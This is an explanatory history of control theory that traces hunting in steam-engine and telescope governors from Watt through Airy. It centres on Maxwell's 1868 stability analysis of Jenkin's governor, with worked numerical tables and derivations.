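# Maxwell's analysis of governor instability and the birth of control theory

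## How a feedback loop can cause the swings it is meant to prevent

A governor is a device that keeps a machine's speed nearly constant while its load or driving power varies. The most familiar kind is the flyball governor, which James Watt applied to the steam engine in the late 1780s. It works through a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its later input. In this case, the engine's speed changes its supply of steam. Some governors, however, made the speed swing repeatedly above and below the intended value, sometimes more and more widely, which engineers called hunting. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell reduced the question of when hunting occurs to one about the roots of an equation. His work is one of the origins of control theory, the mathematical study of self-correcting systems.

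### Watt's governor and its offset

The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle through a belt or gears. Two arms hang from the spindle on hinges, each with a heavy ball at its end, and a linkage joins the arms to the valve that admits steam. If a mill hand disconnects a loom, the engine has less work to do, so it and the spindle speed up. The balls swing outwards and rise, and the linkage narrows the valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder, and the engine stops gaining speed. When someone connects another loom, the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens.

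This arrangement cannot bring the engine back to exactly its old speed after the load changes. At any steady speed, the arms settle at one angle, and the linkage sets one valve opening for that angle. To drive an extra loom, the engine needs a wider opening, which requires the balls to hang lower, and they hang lower only if the spindle turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles below its set speed for as long as the extra load lasts. This lasting difference, called the offset, need not be small. In *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos*, Ball and Holmes analyze a model engine whose settled speed varies inversely with the square root of the load, so a 10% heavier load lowers the speed by about 4.7%.

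Let V be the set speed, P the driving power and R the resistance, and let the governor hold the machine back by an amount F for every unit of speed above V. The speed stops changing when the governor's effect cancels the surplus P − R. Maxwell found in *On Governors* that this happens at a speed of V + (P − R)/F. A larger F makes the offset, (P − R)/F, smaller but never removes it.

F is an example of gain, which is how strongly a loop corrects for a given error. In a Watt governor, the linkage between the arms and the valve sets the gain, which is higher if the valve moves further for a given movement of the balls. Lund University's *Feedback* (2018) models a steam engine whose driving force rises in proportion to the shortfall in speed. If the engine's friction coefficient is 1, a load that would slow it by one unit of speed without a governor slows it by half a unit with a gain of 1 and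 by a fifth of a unit with a gain of 4. The engine also settles at its new speed sooner with the higher gain.

The strongest governor that a workshop can build is the best one only if the driving force changes the instant the speed does, as the model assumes. In a real engine, the governor's balls have weight and take time to move, and steam that has already passed the valve keeps pushing the piston. This delay between an error and the effect of its correction is called the lag.

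### Over-correction in numbers

Suppose first that a governor acts without lag. Its engine is running 10 revolutions per minute too fast, and the governor removes a fraction k of the error at each regular step. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − k. In the numbers below, a negative error means the engine is running too slowly.

| k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
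| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

With k at 0.5 the engine approaches its set speed from one side. With k at 1.5 each correction overshoots, but by less than the error it started from, and the errors shrink just as fast as before. With k at 2.2 each correction leaves an error larger than the one it removed. The errors die away only if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means that k must lie between 0 and 2. At exactly 2 the engine alternates between 10 too fast and 10 too slow for ever, while at 1 a single step removes the whole error. (The same limit of 2 turns up in gradient descent, the stepwise method that trains neural networks.)

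MIT OpenCourseWare's *Designing Control Systems* (2011) gives an example in which a value of 1 is ideal until the sensor readings are delayed. A robot stands 2 metres from a wall and should stand 1 metre from it. Its controller sets a new speed ten times a second, in proportion to the remaining distance. With the right gain, the robot sets off at 10 metres per second, arrives after one step and stops. If the sensor instead reports where the robot was one step earlier, the same gain makes the robot overshoot and swing back and forth for ever.

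The engine behaves the same way. If each correction is k times the previous step's error, the next error equals the present error minus k times the one before it. The error was zero before the disturbance, so the first correction is also zero.

| k, with a lag of one step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.63 |
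| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 | 10 | −44.4 |

In the middle row, the engine is running at exactly its set speed at step 2, so a governor with up-to-date information would make no correction. This one is still acting on the error of 10 from step 1, so it lowers the speed by another 10. A k of 1.5 was safe without the lag, but in the bottom row the outdated corrections do more harm, because at step 3 the governor slows an engine that is already running too slowly.

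We can find the new limit by looking for errors that are multiplied by the same factor z at every step. The rule for the lagged loop then becomes z² = z − k, which gives z = ½ ± √(¼ − k). When k is above ¼, the square root is of a negative number and z is complex, with an ordinary part, ½, and a part that contains i, the square root of −1. Multiplying by a complex number rotates a quantity as well as rescaling it, and the repeated rotation produces an oscillation. The size of z here is √k, so the swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1, which means that one step of lag has halved the permissible gain.

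It has also made the loop slow. The lagged robot recovers fastest at k = ¼, where each step in the long run removes only about half of the error. More lag lowers the limit on the gain further. Matsunaga (1999) quotes the general rule in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (the k in that title is the lag). When the correction runs m steps behind, errors die away only for gains between 0 and 2cos(mπ/(2m + 1)). The upper limit is 2 for no lag, 1 for one step, about 0.62 for two and 0.15 for ten. For long lags, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

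### From equations of motion to roots

A flyball governor acts continuously, and its delays come from the inertia of several moving parts. The equations that describe it relate quantities to their rates of change. They are awkward to solve as they stand, partly because the force that throws the balls outwards grows with the square of the speed.

Linearisation avoids this difficulty by considering only small disturbances. Suppose the set speed is 100 and the engine runs at 101. The square of its speed is 10,201, which is 10,000 plus 200 plus 1. The 200 is proportional to the disturbance, and the 1 is the disturbance squared. Dropping the 1 changes the result very little, and it makes the change in the square proportional to the disturbance. At a speed of 110, the neglected term is 100 against 2,000, so the approximation is less accurate. Ball and Holmes treat every term in their governor's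 equations this way, which leaves equations containing only the disturbances and their rates of change, each multiplied by a constant.

Such equations have solutions of the form e^(nt), where e is the constant 2.718…, t is time and n is a number still to find. The rate of change of e^(nt) is n times e^(nt), so substituting e^(nt) into the equation replaces each rate of change with multiplication by n, and each rate of change of a rate of change with multiplication by n². Every term then contains e^(nt), and dividing by it leaves a polynomial equation in n, called the characteristic equation.

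A weight on a spring is the simplest case that can oscillate. The weight has mass M, the spring pulls it back with a force G per unit of displacement, and a surrounding liquid resists its motion with a force Y per unit of speed. Its motion depends on the roots n of the characteristic equation Mn² + Yn + G = 0. If M and G are both 1 and Y is zero, the roots are ±i and the weight swings indefinitely. If Y is 0.2, the roots are about −0.1 ± i and the swings slowly fade. If Y is 2.5, the roots are −0.5 and −2, and the weight slowly returns to rest without swinging.

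The resistance Y is a damping force that grows with the speed of the motion and takes energy out of an oscillation. Dry friction, which makes a part stick and then slip, does not grow with speed. In *A History of Automatic Control*, Bissell counts such irregular friction in the mechanism among the causes of hunting.

The roots of larger systems have the same meaning. A real root makes a disturbance shrink steadily if it is negative and grow steadily if it is positive. Complex roots come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and each pair contributes a motion of the form e^(at)cos(bt + β), where β only sets the starting point of the swing. The imaginary part, b, sets how fast the machine oscillates, and the real part, a, determines whether the oscillation fades or grows. Steady running is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away, if every root has a negative real part. Even one root with a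 positive real part makes it unstable, because an ordinary disturbance sets off a little of every component and the growing one eventually becomes larger than the rest.

Two kinds of failure follow from this. Hunting comes from a complex pair of roots whose real part is zero or positive. Runaway, a disturbance that grows without oscillating, comes from a positive real root. In the stepwise example without lag, runaway requires a negative k, which corresponds to a linkage connected backwards, so that the valve opens when the engine speeds up. With k at −0.2, the errors grow from 10 to 12, 14.4 and 17.3. A k of 2.2 gives errors of the same sizes, but with alternating signs. Reducing the gain far enough cures the hunting, but it only slows the runaway caused by a backward linkage, which is cured by reversing the connection.

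### Stable, accurate, or neither

An example from Lund University shows how the roots move as the gain rises. The loop has three elements in series. One adds up its input over time, and the other two respond sluggishly to theirs. With a gain of K, the characteristic equation is n³ + 3n² + 2n + K = 0. One root is always negative, and its part of the motion dies out quickly. The slowest of the other roots determine the motion an observer would see.

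| Gain K | Deciding roots | What a disturbance does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | creeps back without swinging |
| 1 | −0.34 ± 0.56i | swings and soon fades |
| 3 | −0.16 ± 1.05i | swings faster and fades more slowly |
| 6 | ±1.41i | swings for ever |
| 7 | 0.04 ± 1.51i | swings and grows |

Raising the gain helps up to a point. Past that point, each increase makes the disturbance take longer to fade, until at a gain of 6 it does not fade at all. Someone who had tried only low gains would have no reason to expect this, since every increase so far had made the machine better.

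In the linear equations, the swings in the bottom row grow without limit. A real valve limits them because it cannot move past fully open or fully shut. According to the University of Stuttgart, a Watt governor with too high a gain usually ends up in a lasting oscillation of both the engine's speed and the height of the balls. An engineer can use the roots to predict that steady running will fail, and roughly how fast the first swings will come, but not how large the swings will finally become.

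A stable machine does not necessarily settle at the right speed. An engine with no governor can be stable, since friction alone brings it to some steady speed after every change of load, but that speed may be useless to the mill. Conversely, in the stepwise example with k at 2, the engine's average speed is exactly the set speed, but the engine never runs at that speed.

Integral action removes offset by applying a correction that keeps building up for as long as an error lasts, so the valve can come to rest only when the error is zero. But the accumulated correction does not vanish when the error does. An engine that has been running slow reaches its set speed with the valve still too far open, and overshoots. With integral action alone and no damping, the simplest engine model has the characteristic equation n² + c = 0, where c is a positive constant, and so it oscillates forever. If Lund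 University's engine has an inertia, a friction coefficient and a gain all equal to 1, moderate integral action gives a double root at −1 and no swing. Integral action fifty times as fast gives −1 ± 7i, and the engine then crosses its set speed several times before it settles. The lag of a real valve can make such a loop unstable. Bissell recounts that nineteenth-century builders faced this trade-off, since Watt's type of governor left an offset and the designs that avoided one often had trouble with stability.

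## Mill engines and telescope drives before 1868

### From millstones to steam engines

The whirling balls of Watt's governor came from flour milling. The upper millstone tends to ride up as it turns faster, which spoils the flour, so English and Scottish millwrights built lift-tenters, which pressed the stones back together. Robert Hilton's lift-tenter of 1785 sensed the speed from the draught of a fan. Two years later Thomas Mead patented a windmill with two sets of centrifugal pendulums, weights that swing outwards as their shaft speeds up. Mayr (1970) explains in *The Origins of Feedback Control* that one set worked the lift-tenter while the other reduced the area of the sails. Less sail slowed the mill, so the second linkage formed a feedback loop for speed.

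Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton were then building the Albion Mill in London to show what Watt's new rotary engine could do. In May 1788 Boulton saw a lift-tenter there, presumably the work of their young supervisor John Rennie, and described it in a letter to Watt. Watt had designed a governor for the steam engine by November, and the first one went onto the firm's "Lap" engine around the end of the year. Ball and Holmes write that Watt patented it in 1789, but Mayr says he did not, because he saw the governor as an old device put to a new use. Bissell adds that Mead had essentially patented it already. The partners tried to keep the governor secret instead, and asked their first customers to hide it from visitors. A competitor had copied it by 1793, and over the next ten years it spread throughout England.

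Histories of control theory often say that England had 75,000 governors by 1868. In *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations*, Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2021) write that "about" that many English engines had Watt governors, and Ball and Holmes call the number an estimate. Both cite M. Denny's *Watt steam governor stability*, a 2002 physics journal article. The university lecture slides *Feedback Control* give "more than 75,000" without a source. None of the three cites a nineteenth-century count.

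The figure of 75,000 for 1868 is not absurd. English builders had made just over 2,000 steam engines by 1800, and growth of about 5.5% a year would produce that figure by 1868. But it is a modern estimate of unknown basis, good to an order of magnitude at best, and it doesn't show how many engines hunted. Kuznetsov and colleagues state that engines often ran unstably and that accidents were quite common, but they do not describe a case.

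### Two kinds of hunting

Bennett traces reports of hunting to the early years of the nineteenth century in *A Brief History of Automatic Control* (1996). When an engine hunted, the governor's balls swung regularly in and out while the engine raced and slowed. Other engines with the same type of governor ran well, which must have made the fault hard to diagnose.

Friction was one cause. *A Treatise on Working the Steam Engine*, a practical manual that probably dates from after 1868, reports "scores of cases" in which the speed had to change by 4 to 5% before the governor could move the valves. Worn joints added slack, so the balls had to travel some way before the valve gear responded.

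A sticking valve alone can keep an engine's speed swinging. Suppose the valve stays put until the speed has changed by 4% since it last moved, then jumps to the opening that matches the position of the balls. If it has stuck slightly too far open, the engine gains speed until, after a 4% rise, the valve jumps to an opening that is slightly too narrow. The engine then slows, and the valve does not move again until the speed has fallen by 4%. The swing continues at a constant size.

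More force at the valve, or less friction, narrows a swing of this kind. Hunting caused by lag instead requires less gain or more damping. A mill owner who fitted heavier balls and oiled the joints might therefore cure one engine but have no effect on a neighbouring one with the same symptom.

### Remedies found by trial

Bennett describes seventy years of efforts to improve on Watt's design, with thousands of patents worldwide. Many inventors wanted to remove the offset, while others wanted a governor that could run faster and pull harder.

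Charles Porter's loaded governor of 1858 could run faster than a plain governor. In a plain governor, the balls are in balance when ω² = g/h, where ω is the rate of rotation, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the vertical distance from the top of the arms down to the balls. At 60 revolutions per minute, h is about 25 centimetres. At 180 it is under 3 centimetres, so the arms are almost horizontal and have little room left to rise. Porter made the balls lift a heavy weight that slid on the spindle. If the weight has mass M, each ball has mass m and all the arms are equal, the balance becomes ω² = (1 + M/m)g/h. A weight eight times as heavy as one ball therefore lets the governor turn three times as fast with its arms at the same angle.

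It also multiplies the force at the valve by nine for the same percentage change in speed. If friction in the valve gear equals a tenth of one ball's weight, the speed must change by 5% before a plain governor moves, but only by about 0.6% before the loaded one does. This deals with the complaint in the *Treatise*. The offset does not change, because a given movement of the balls still requires the same percentage change in speed.

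Thomas Pickering (1862) and William Hartnell (1872) used springs, which made governors fast and small. An operator could also choose the running speed by setting the spring's tension, according to the control engineer MacFarlane, quoted in *Hopf Bifurcations in a Watt Governor With a Spring* (2008).

The same adjustment could make the governor unstable. The spring pulls each ball inwards with a force s(r − r₀), where r is the ball's distance from the spindle, s is the spring's stiffness and r₀ is the distance at which the spring would go slack. The balls are in balance when ω² = (s/m)(1 − r₀/r), where ω is the spindle's angular speed and m is the mass of each ball. While r₀ is positive, the balls move in a wider circle at higher speeds, as in any governor with offset. Tightening the spring lowers r₀. When r₀ reaches zero, the balls balance at the same speed at every distance, so the offset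 disappears. If r₀ becomes negative, a ball that starts to move outwards keeps going until it hits a stop.

Engineers called a governor that balances at only one speed isochronous. Christiaan Huygens and Robert Hooke designed one in the seventeenth century, well before the steam engine, with balls that followed a parabola. A ball on a curved track balances when the slope equals ω²r/g. On a parabola the slope grows in proportion to r, so the ball balances at every point of the track at the same speed. At any higher speed it keeps climbing. Fuller (1976), in *The Early Development of Control Theory*, proves that such a governor has integral action and so eliminates offset.

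The brothers Werner and William Siemens used gears for the same purpose in their chronometric governor of the 1840s. A chronometric governor by Hick in the Science Museum Group collection is dated 1840, so the type predates the Siemens patent of 1846. The engine turned one shaft of a differential gear, and a pendulum revolving at its own steady rate controlled a second. The third shaft turned at a rate set by the difference between them and moved the steam valve. If the engine ran slightly fast, the third shaft kept closing the valve until the two speeds agreed. The engine supplied the force to move the valve, so the balls no longer had to.

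The chronometric governor removed both the offset and the weakness, but its gearing amounted to integral action, which makes an engine without damping oscillate indefinitely. The governor therefore needed friction in the engine or an added damper to settle. Siemens later tried a liquid governor, one of the designs Maxwell analysed.

A damper can be as simple as a piston moving through oil or water. It exerts no force on parts at rest, so it adds no offset, but it slows the governor's response to load changes. Fleeming Jenkin's laboratory governor of 1863 used a weight hanging in a liquid as a damper.

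### Airy's whirling ball

Astronomers needed steadier rotation than any mill did. The Earth's rotation carries a star near the celestial equator across a fixed telescope's view at about 15 arcseconds per second (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Clockwork keeps the star still in the view by turning the telescope the opposite way, about an axis parallel to the Earth's. If the drive runs 1% fast, the star drifts 9 arcseconds in a minute, roughly a fifth of Jupiter's apparent width.

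An ordinary clock keeps far better time than that, but its mechanism releases the gears one tick at a time, so it would move the telescope in jerks. A conical pendulum, a ball that whirls in a circle at the end of a hinged arm, turns smoothly. It can also act as a governor if its outward movement brakes the clockwork. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, showed in an 1840 paper that drives of this kind could become unstable.

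The trouble lies in the ball's freedom to swing in and out as it goes round. Take a single pendulum with an arm of length a at an angle θ to the vertical, and ignore the rest of the machinery. If nothing drives or brakes the spindle, the ball turns more slowly as it swings outwards, like a skater who spreads her arms, and its rate of rotation times sin²θ keeps a constant value H. The motion then obeys

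(dθ/dt)² + H²/sin²θ − (2g/a)cos θ = D,

where D is another constant. Airy arrived at an equation of this form, which has no solution in terms of the usual elementary functions. Small swings are much easier. If the ball normally circles at an angle α, linearisation shows that it swings in and out √(1 + 3cos²α) times in each revolution. At 30 degrees that is 1.8 times, and nothing in the equation makes the swing die away.

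If the brake presses harder as the ball moves out, it keeps slowing the spindle for a quarter of a swing after the ball has reached its furthest point and started back. The ball is then moving too slowly to stay up, and it falls in too far. With the arm at 30 degrees and time measured so that one revolution takes 2π units, the characteristic equation is n³ + 3.25n + k = 0, where k is the gain of the brake.

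The roots of a cubic equation with no n² term add up to zero. Here one root is real and negative, so the other two have positive real parts, and the swing grows. With the gain k at 0.5, it grows by about 60% in every revolution. Cutting k to 0.05 reduces the growth to 5%, but the swing grows at any positive gain. Damping the ball's in-and-out motion adds an n² term. If the equation becomes n³ + 0.5n² + 3.25n + 0.5 = 0, each revolution shrinks the swing to about a third of its size.

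This is a modern shortcut through a simplified drive, and Airy did not write it this way. Bennett and Fuller disagree about how far he got. Bennett writes that Airy had difficulty finding the conditions for stable running, and that his second paper, in 1851, did state such conditions, but so tersely that nobody can tell how he reached them. Fuller gives Airy more credit and finds a disguised form of linearisation in his working. He also analyses Airy's system with Nyquist diagrams, a twentieth-century graphical test of stability. They confirm that the governor tends to resonate and that the resonance makes the whole loop less stable, as Airy had found.

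The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Airy could not solve the full equation, but he did not need to in order to judge the stability of steady running, which depends only on small swings. Fuller's evidence about what Airy understood is better, because it comes from checking Airy's conclusions against an independent method. Bennett objects that the derivation is missing, which also mattered, because a reader in 1851 who could not follow the steps could not have repeated them for a different machine.

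Clockmakers used a cruder method to avoid the resonance. Maxwell describes clockwork in which the conical pendulum revolves inside a circular case. When the speed rises, the ball presses against the wall and friction slows the clockwork. The wall also keeps the ball from swinging outwards, so an oscillation cannot build up. But the friction depends on the excess speed, so a speed offset remains. Maxwell called such a device a moderator, because it reduces a change of speed without cancelling it.

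### Could anyone explain hunting?

*Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations* (2025), a mathematical paper, calls the oscillations of early governors "inexplicable" to the engineers of the time. Porter's weight and the clockmaker's circular case both worked, but a builder could fit either one without knowing why the old governor had performed poorly, so they do not contradict that claim. The manual's remarks on friction and worn joints offer a rough explanation, but they probably come too late to show what mill engineers knew before 1868.

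By 1840 Airy had used equations to trace the instability of a particular kind of drive to the motion of its own governor. Jean-Victor Poncelet, a French engineer and mathematician, had already described a governor's motion with differential equations in papers published in 1826 and 1836, but according to Bennett he too could not determine the conditions for stability.

Little of this reached the people who built engines. Bissell remarks that even at the end of the century few engineers were concerned with the dynamics of feedback. Physicists knew little more about self-sustaining oscillations. Airy had written about one such case, the human voice, early in his career, but Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, could find only one later author who cited that paper, the self-taught engineer Henry Dircks, in an eccentric 1861 history of perpetual motion machines. The physicists Kelvin and Tait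 at first dismissed the kind of self-exciting oscillation that linear equations can describe, mistakenly reasoning that it would be perpetual motion. The energy for such an oscillation comes from a source such as a steam engine's boiler or a telescope drive's falling weight.

It is therefore too strong to say that hunting was "inexplicable" to Airy, though that may be fair to say of most engineers who dealt with it. Nobody had a general rule for determining from the masses, springs and friction of a proposed governor whether it would hunt. According to Bennett, mathematicians and physicists commonly knew by 1868 that a machine becomes unstable when a complex root of its characteristic equation acquires a positive real part. They did not know how to find the sign of that real part from the coefficients without first solving the equation.

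## Maxwell's 1868 paper and Jenkin's governor

In 1868 Maxwell published a stability rule for machines whose characteristic equation is a cubic. His main example was a laboratory governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. It kept a coil of wire spinning steadily in the experiments that fixed the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance.

### The spinning coil

In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to set standards for electrical measurement. According to IEEE Milestones' *Standardisation of the OHM*, Jenkin was its secretary, and its members included Maxwell and the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. The committee determined its unit of resistance in 1863 and 1864 with a rotating coil that the Science Museum Group still holds.

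The coil spun about a vertical axis in the Earth's magnetic field. The field induced a current in the moving wire, and the current deflected a small magnet that hung at the coil's centre. A stronger field would have induced more current, but it would also have held the magnet back more strongly, so the field's strength did not affect the deflection. The coil's resistance was proportional to the speed of rotation divided by the tangent of the magnet's deflection, with a constant that depended on the coil's dimensions and windings. An unnoticed error of 1% in the speed would therefore have made the unit of resistance wrong by 1%.

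Thomson wrote in his *Note on the Contributions of Fleeming Jenkin* that Maxwell and Jenkin did most of the experimental work. The Cavendish Laboratory's catalogue entry, *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, adds that they needed the governor to control the spinning coil.

The evidence suggests that Maxwell's paper grew out of laboratory work, though modern accounts sometimes say that hunting in factory engines prompted it. In September 1863 he was already writing to Thomson about a governor that combined Thomson's design with Jenkin's, and the same combination appears in the paper. He mentions steam engines there only twice, both times in passing. Maxwell also had a theoretical interest in governors. In *On Physical Lines of Force*, which he began publishing in 1861, he had related one of William Siemens's geared governors to electromagnetic phenomena.

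Maxwell met the problem through the ohm experiments, but he had thought about stability before. *James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science* (2015) connects the paper with his earlier essay on Saturn's rings. Maxwell reasoned that because the rings had lasted so long, any correct model of them had to be stable. A solid uniform ring failed this test because the slightest displacement would run away until the ring fell onto the planet. A ring of separate satellites could survive if Saturn's mass was more than 0.4352μ² times the ring's, where μ is the number of satellites. With 100 satellites, the planet must be more than 4,352 times as heavy as the ring. If it is lighter, the satellites oscillate more and more widely until they collide.

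### Moderators and governors

Maxwell began by separating moderators, which leave an offset, from governors, which remove it. He took the distinction from Siemens, who had explained in *On Uniform Rotation* (1866) that Watt's device can move the steam valve only if the engine's speed changes. Maxwell's moderators included Watt's device, the clockwork pendulum in its circular case, and a water brake by the engineer James Thomson. When the water brake speeds up, it pumps water over a rim, and the work of lifting and throwing the water holds the machine back.

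A moderator applies its correcting force straight to the machine. Let v be the amount by which the machine's speed exceeds the set speed V. Let M be the machine's moment of inertia, which measures how strongly it resists a change in its rate of rotation. With driving power P, resistance R and gain F, as before, the equation of motion is

M dv/dt = P − R − Fv.

In a true governor, the correcting force acts on a separate moving part that operates a brake on the machine. This part can stay at rest only when the machine runs at the set speed, which makes this a form of integral action.

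Maxwell also noticed that if nothing resists the moving part except its own inertia, the part's speed at any moment is proportional to the total angle the machine has gained or lost since the disturbance began. The part therefore comes to rest only when the machine has also made up its lost turns. A clock driven this way would return to the right time as well as the right rate.

Whether the part does come to rest is a question of stability. Maxwell wrote that a disturbance may grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing more and more widely or swing less and less widely. In a good governor, every part of the disturbance must shrink, with or without swinging. He then stated the equivalent condition, that all the roots must have negative real parts. (He followed the usage of his time in calling real roots "possible" and complex roots "impossible".)

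He also suggested why inventors had missed the danger. They focused on how a governor was designed to act, which a real root usually describes. The oscillation comes from a complex pair of roots, and it may get worse while the designed action improves.

### Two equations for Jenkin's governor

In Jenkin's governor, weights spun with the main shaft and pressed outwards against the rim of a wheel that could turn separately on the same axis. Friction at the rim dragged this wheel round, which tightened a brake on the main shaft. A hanging weight pulled the wheel the other way to release the brake when the shaft slowed.

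A spring held the spinning weights off the rim until the shaft reached a minimum speed V₁. Above V₁, the drag grew with the square of the speed, but the speed varied so little that Maxwell linearised the drag to F times the excess over V₁. The drag balances the pull of the hanging weight, W, at the set speed, V = V₁ + W/F.

The set speed depends on the friction at the rim because F does. Suppose V₁ is 95 and W/F is 5, so V is 100. If the friction rises by 20%, W/F falls to about 4.2 and the governor holds the machine at 99.2, just as steadily as before. Maxwell himself pointed out this weakness, which arises because nobody can keep two rubbing surfaces in exactly the same condition.

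The equations contain five constants.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | moment of inertia of the machine |
| B | moment of inertia of the loose wheel and the parts that move with it |
| F | drag between the shaft and the wheel for each unit of excess speed |
| Y | damping of the wheel for each unit of the wheel's own speed |
| G | braking force on the machine for each unit that the wheel turns |

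For any steady load, there is one position of the wheel at which the brake exactly absorbs the surplus power. Let u be the wheel's distance from that position. The constant forces then cancel, and Maxwell's two equations become

M dv/dt = −Fv − Gu

B d²u/dt² = Fv − Y du/dt.

According to the first equation, the brake and the friction at the rim both slow a machine that is running too fast. The friction resists the shaft as strongly as it drags the wheel. The second equation describes the wheel, which the friction drives forward and the damping holds back.

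To find the characteristic equation, replace v with v₀e^(nt) and u with u₀e^(nt), where v₀ and u₀ are constants. The equations become (Mn + F)v₀ = −Gu₀ and (Bn² + Yn)u₀ = Fv₀. Multiplying them together and cancelling v₀u₀ leaves (Mn + F)(Bn² + Yn) = −FG, or

MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0.

### The condition and its proof

Maxwell's condition for stability is that

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) is greater than G/B.

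Multiplying both sides by B gives a more usable form, in which the brake's gain G must be less than Y(F/M + Y/B). Maxwell stated the condition without proof, remarking only that one root is "evidently" real and negative.

Åström starts a proof in *Governors and Stability Theory* by factoring the cubic, and a few lines of algebra complete it. Dividing the cubic by its leading coefficient gives n³ + pn² + qn + r = 0. For Jenkin's governor, p = F/M + Y/B, q = FY/MB and r = FG/MB, which are all positive if the wheel has some damping.

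Every cubic with real coefficients has at least one real root. If that root is −a, the cubic factors as (n + a)(n² + bn + c). Multiplying out the brackets shows that

p = a + b, q = ab + c, r = ac.

The real root must be negative, because if n were zero or positive, the terms of the cubic could not sum to zero. Therefore a is positive, and so is c, which equals r/a. The remaining factor, n² + bn + c, has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring, with b as the damping. Its roots have negative real parts exactly when b is positive.

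The last step is to find the sign of b without solving anything. From the three equations above,

pq − r = (a + b)(ab + c) − ac = b(a² + ab + c) = b(a² + q).

Since a² + q is positive, b has the same sign as pq − r. The machine is therefore stable exactly when pq is greater than r. Putting in the values for Jenkin's governor gives Maxwell's condition.

A builder could apply this with little more than arithmetic. Maxwell said a builder could measure F by putting the brake out of gear, fixing the loose wheel and running the machine at two levels of driving power. If 2 extra units of power raise the speed by 2 units, F is 1. To measure G, the builder would let the governor act and divide the same change in power by the distance the brake moves. Maxwell gave no such test for the damping Y.

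### The dancing motion

Suppose M, B and F are all 1 and Y is 0.5. The cubic is then n³ + 1.5n² + 0.5n + G = 0, and the condition limits G to 0.5 × (1 + 0.5), or 0.75. The last column of the table gives the size of each swing as a percentage of the one before.

| Brake gain G | Real root | Complex pair | Size of each swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.23 | −0.14 ± 0.38i | 10% |
| 0.5 | −1.40 | −0.05 ± 0.60i | 58% |
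| 0.75 | −1.50 | ±0.71i | 100% |
| 1 | −1.58 | 0.04 ± 0.79i | 139% |

The real root becomes more negative down the table, so an inventor who considered only that root would conclude that every increase in G was an improvement. But the real part of the complex pair increases. At G = 0.75 the machine oscillates steadily, and above that the swings grow.

Maxwell reported that this happened to the actual machine. Jenkin's governor had adjustments that altered its regulating power. As Jenkin tightened it, the regulation became more and more rapid, until there was "a dancing motion of the governor" and the main shaft began to jerk.

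Maxwell did not say which part Jenkin adjusted. The adjustment probably increased G, because a higher F alone would have raised the limit on G and so could not have started the dancing. The match between theory and machine is only qualitative, because the paper gives no masses, speeds or settings to compare with the calculated limit. Maxwell noted that the dancing would stop growing when the governor reached the limits of its movement.

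His remedy was to hang the weight W in a thick liquid, which increases Y. Increasing Y from 0.5 to 1 raises the limit on G from 0.75 to 2. With G at 1, each swing is then about 64% smaller than the one before, instead of 39% larger.

If the wheel had no damping, the limit would be zero and the governor would be unstable however gently the brake acted. When the machine returns to its set speed, the drag on the wheel balances the hanging weight, but an undamped wheel is still moving and keeps tightening the brake. The wheel begins to turn back only after the machine has run too slowly for some time.

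Damping can slow the recovery. With G at only 0.04, a disturbance takes about 6 units of time to halve if Y is 0.5, and about 16 if Y is 1. The machine also no longer makes up all its lost turns. It returns to the right speed but stays ahead or behind by an angle equal to Y/F times the distance the wheel has moved. This offset would matter in a clock, but hardly in the ohm experiments, which needed only a steady speed.

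A heavier machine would have made matters worse. Doubling M lowers the limit on G from 0.75 to 0.5, because the friction at the rim then takes longer to slow the shaft. (Vyshnegradskii later found that a heavier flywheel has the opposite effect on a steam engine with a Watt governor.)

### Governors with moving arms

Thomson and the French physicist Léon Foucault built governors with isochronous arms, which balance only at the set speed. In Thomson's design, a spring held the arms in, and the spring's pull on a fixed point worked a friction brake. Foucault used weights and levers instead of a spring. Friction from the levers supplied part of the braking, and the rest came from a fan that passed more or less air as the levers moved.

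The arms and the shaft disturb each other. Opening arms slow the shaft, and a slower shaft lets the arms fall back in. With no brake and no damping, this exchange goes on for ever. If A is the moment of inertia of the rotating parts, B that of the arms' own movement and φ the angle of the arms, each swing takes √(AB)/(dA/dφ) revolutions. (Maxwell's paper has this fraction upside down.)

Maxwell added damping X to the shaft and Y to the arms, along with a brake that resists the shaft with a force of G for each unit of φ. Let K be the set speed times dA/dφ, which measures how strongly the arms and shaft affect each other. The characteristic equation is again a cubic,

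ABn³ + (AY + BX)n² + (XY + K²)n + GK = 0,

and the condition pq > r becomes

(X/A + Y/B)(XY + K²) > GK.

If A, B and K are 1 and both dampings are 0.1, G can be at most about 0.2. Doubling both dampings roughly doubles the limit. With no damping, any brake makes the swings grow, the same fault as in the undamped telescope drive of Airy's type.

Maxwell put Airy's newer governors at Greenwich in nearly the same class. They used a differential gear like Siemens's, and the pendulum carried a fan that dipped further or less far into a liquid depending on the pendulum's angle. For other machines, Maxwell suggested attaching a vessel of thick liquid to the shaft. At a steady speed the liquid turns with the vessel and has no effect, but it resists quick changes in speed. He added that a machine might not need a special damper, because its lubricating oil also resists motion.

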